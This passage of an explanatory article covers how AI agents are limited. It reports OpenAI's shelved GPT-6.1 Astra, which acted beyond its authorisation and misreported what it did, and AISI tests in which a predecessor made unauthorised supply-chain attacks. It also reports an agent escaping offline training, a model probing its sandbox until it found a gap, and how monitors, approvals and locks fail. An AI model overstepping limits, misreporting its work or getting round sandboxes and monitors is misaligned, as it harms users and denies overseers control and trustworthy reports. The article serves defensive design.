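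The more times an agent tries to get past an imperfect barrier, the more likely it is to succeed. If a barrier stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries once has a 1% chance of getting through, while one that tries 100 times has a 63% chance. The same barrier that held against last year's agent may therefore fail against a more persistent one this year, even if the new agent is no cleverer at each attempt.

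OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests based on the failures. It also found that its models retained instructions less well on long tasks, and trained this one to retain them better. A new monitor follows the whole task and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the company judged all those they missed to be low in severity.

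One of those misses was a command to stop every process that the agent had permission to stop. It did no damage because it timed out, which looks more like luck than a sign that the miss was minor. OpenAI has restored limited access within the company and reported in July that it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards since.

### The model that OpenAI didn't release

Two months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. The company had planned to release it in October 2026 for use in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite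 meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The same model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was hard to build an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope. An agent may treat a missing permission as an obstacle, just like a missing file. Training that rewards finished tasks could teach it to get around both, unless developers also reward it for stopping when it lacks permission.

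The evidence comes from OpenAI's internal tests, though a company has little reason to invent faults that delay its own product. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had found a similar problem in the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests.

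Some runs included an explicit statement that anything not listed was out of scope. The model sometimes recognised that an action was outside the limit and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it. Clearer wording wouldn't have helped in those cases, since the model had understood the limit. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, so the rates don't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use.

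Monitoring can limit the damage when a barrier fails, if somebody acts on the alarm quickly. On September 20, an agent in training at OpenAI reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take about 900 more actions in that time. A system that paused the agent automatically would avoid that delay, but it would sometimes interrupt the agent needlessly.

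OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further safeguards. It also planned to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at staying in scope, and to keep refining the model, according to Digital Trends. A few weeks later, Anthropic announced the wider use of auto mode, making it normal for agents to work without human approval. Both companies were still limiting their agents, though, because Anthropic puts a check between its agent and each risky action.

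### Words or locks?

Each kind of limit depends on something different, and each failed at least once in the tests and incidents of 2026.

| Kind of limit | What it depends on | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The agent's compliance | A model posted publicly after OpenAI told it to use only Slack |
| Human approval | The reviewer's attention | Testers approved 86% of dangerous commands |
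| Approval by a classifier | A second model's judgement | The classifier allowed 11% of the same commands |
| Restricted access | Software without gaps | A model found a weakness in its sandbox |

The owner could tell her agent never to order more than 75 units, or she could have the supplier reject any larger order. The supplier's limit works even if the agent forgets the instruction, misreads it or decides that this week is an exception. The limit has to cover the week's total, or the agent could place two orders of 75. The agent also can't have the password that sets the limit, or it could raise the limit itself. In one incident at Anthropic, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to get a role with full control of the account. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught the mismatch.

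Locks can only enforce simple limits, however. The supplier can reject an order for 500 units but can't tell whether 70 is right this week. It also can't enforce an instruction such as "don't commit us to anything while I'm negotiating". Restricting access also takes work, because somebody has to adjust the settings whenever the agent needs a new tool. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance for this reason. Owners will therefore need to set the finer limits through instructions and should save locks for mistakes they can't risk.

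Using both an instruction and a limit in the supplier's system gives less protection than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Suppose the agent disregards its instruction in one week out of 100, and the supplier's system wrongly accepts one oversized order in 1,000. If the two failures were independent, an oversized order would get through only once in 100,000 weeks. But an agent that disregards its instruction may also look for a way around the supplier's system. If it succeeds half the time, an oversized order gets through once in 200 weeks. OpenAI's long-running model failed in this way when it disregarded its instruction and then worked at the sandbox until it found a gap.

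The owner can also use a lock to detect attempts to exceed 75 units, if the supplier tells her about every order it rejects. An agent that has never tried may be following its instructions, but one that has tried six times this month would exceed the limit as soon as it found a gap, so she should find out why it keeps trying before it succeeds.
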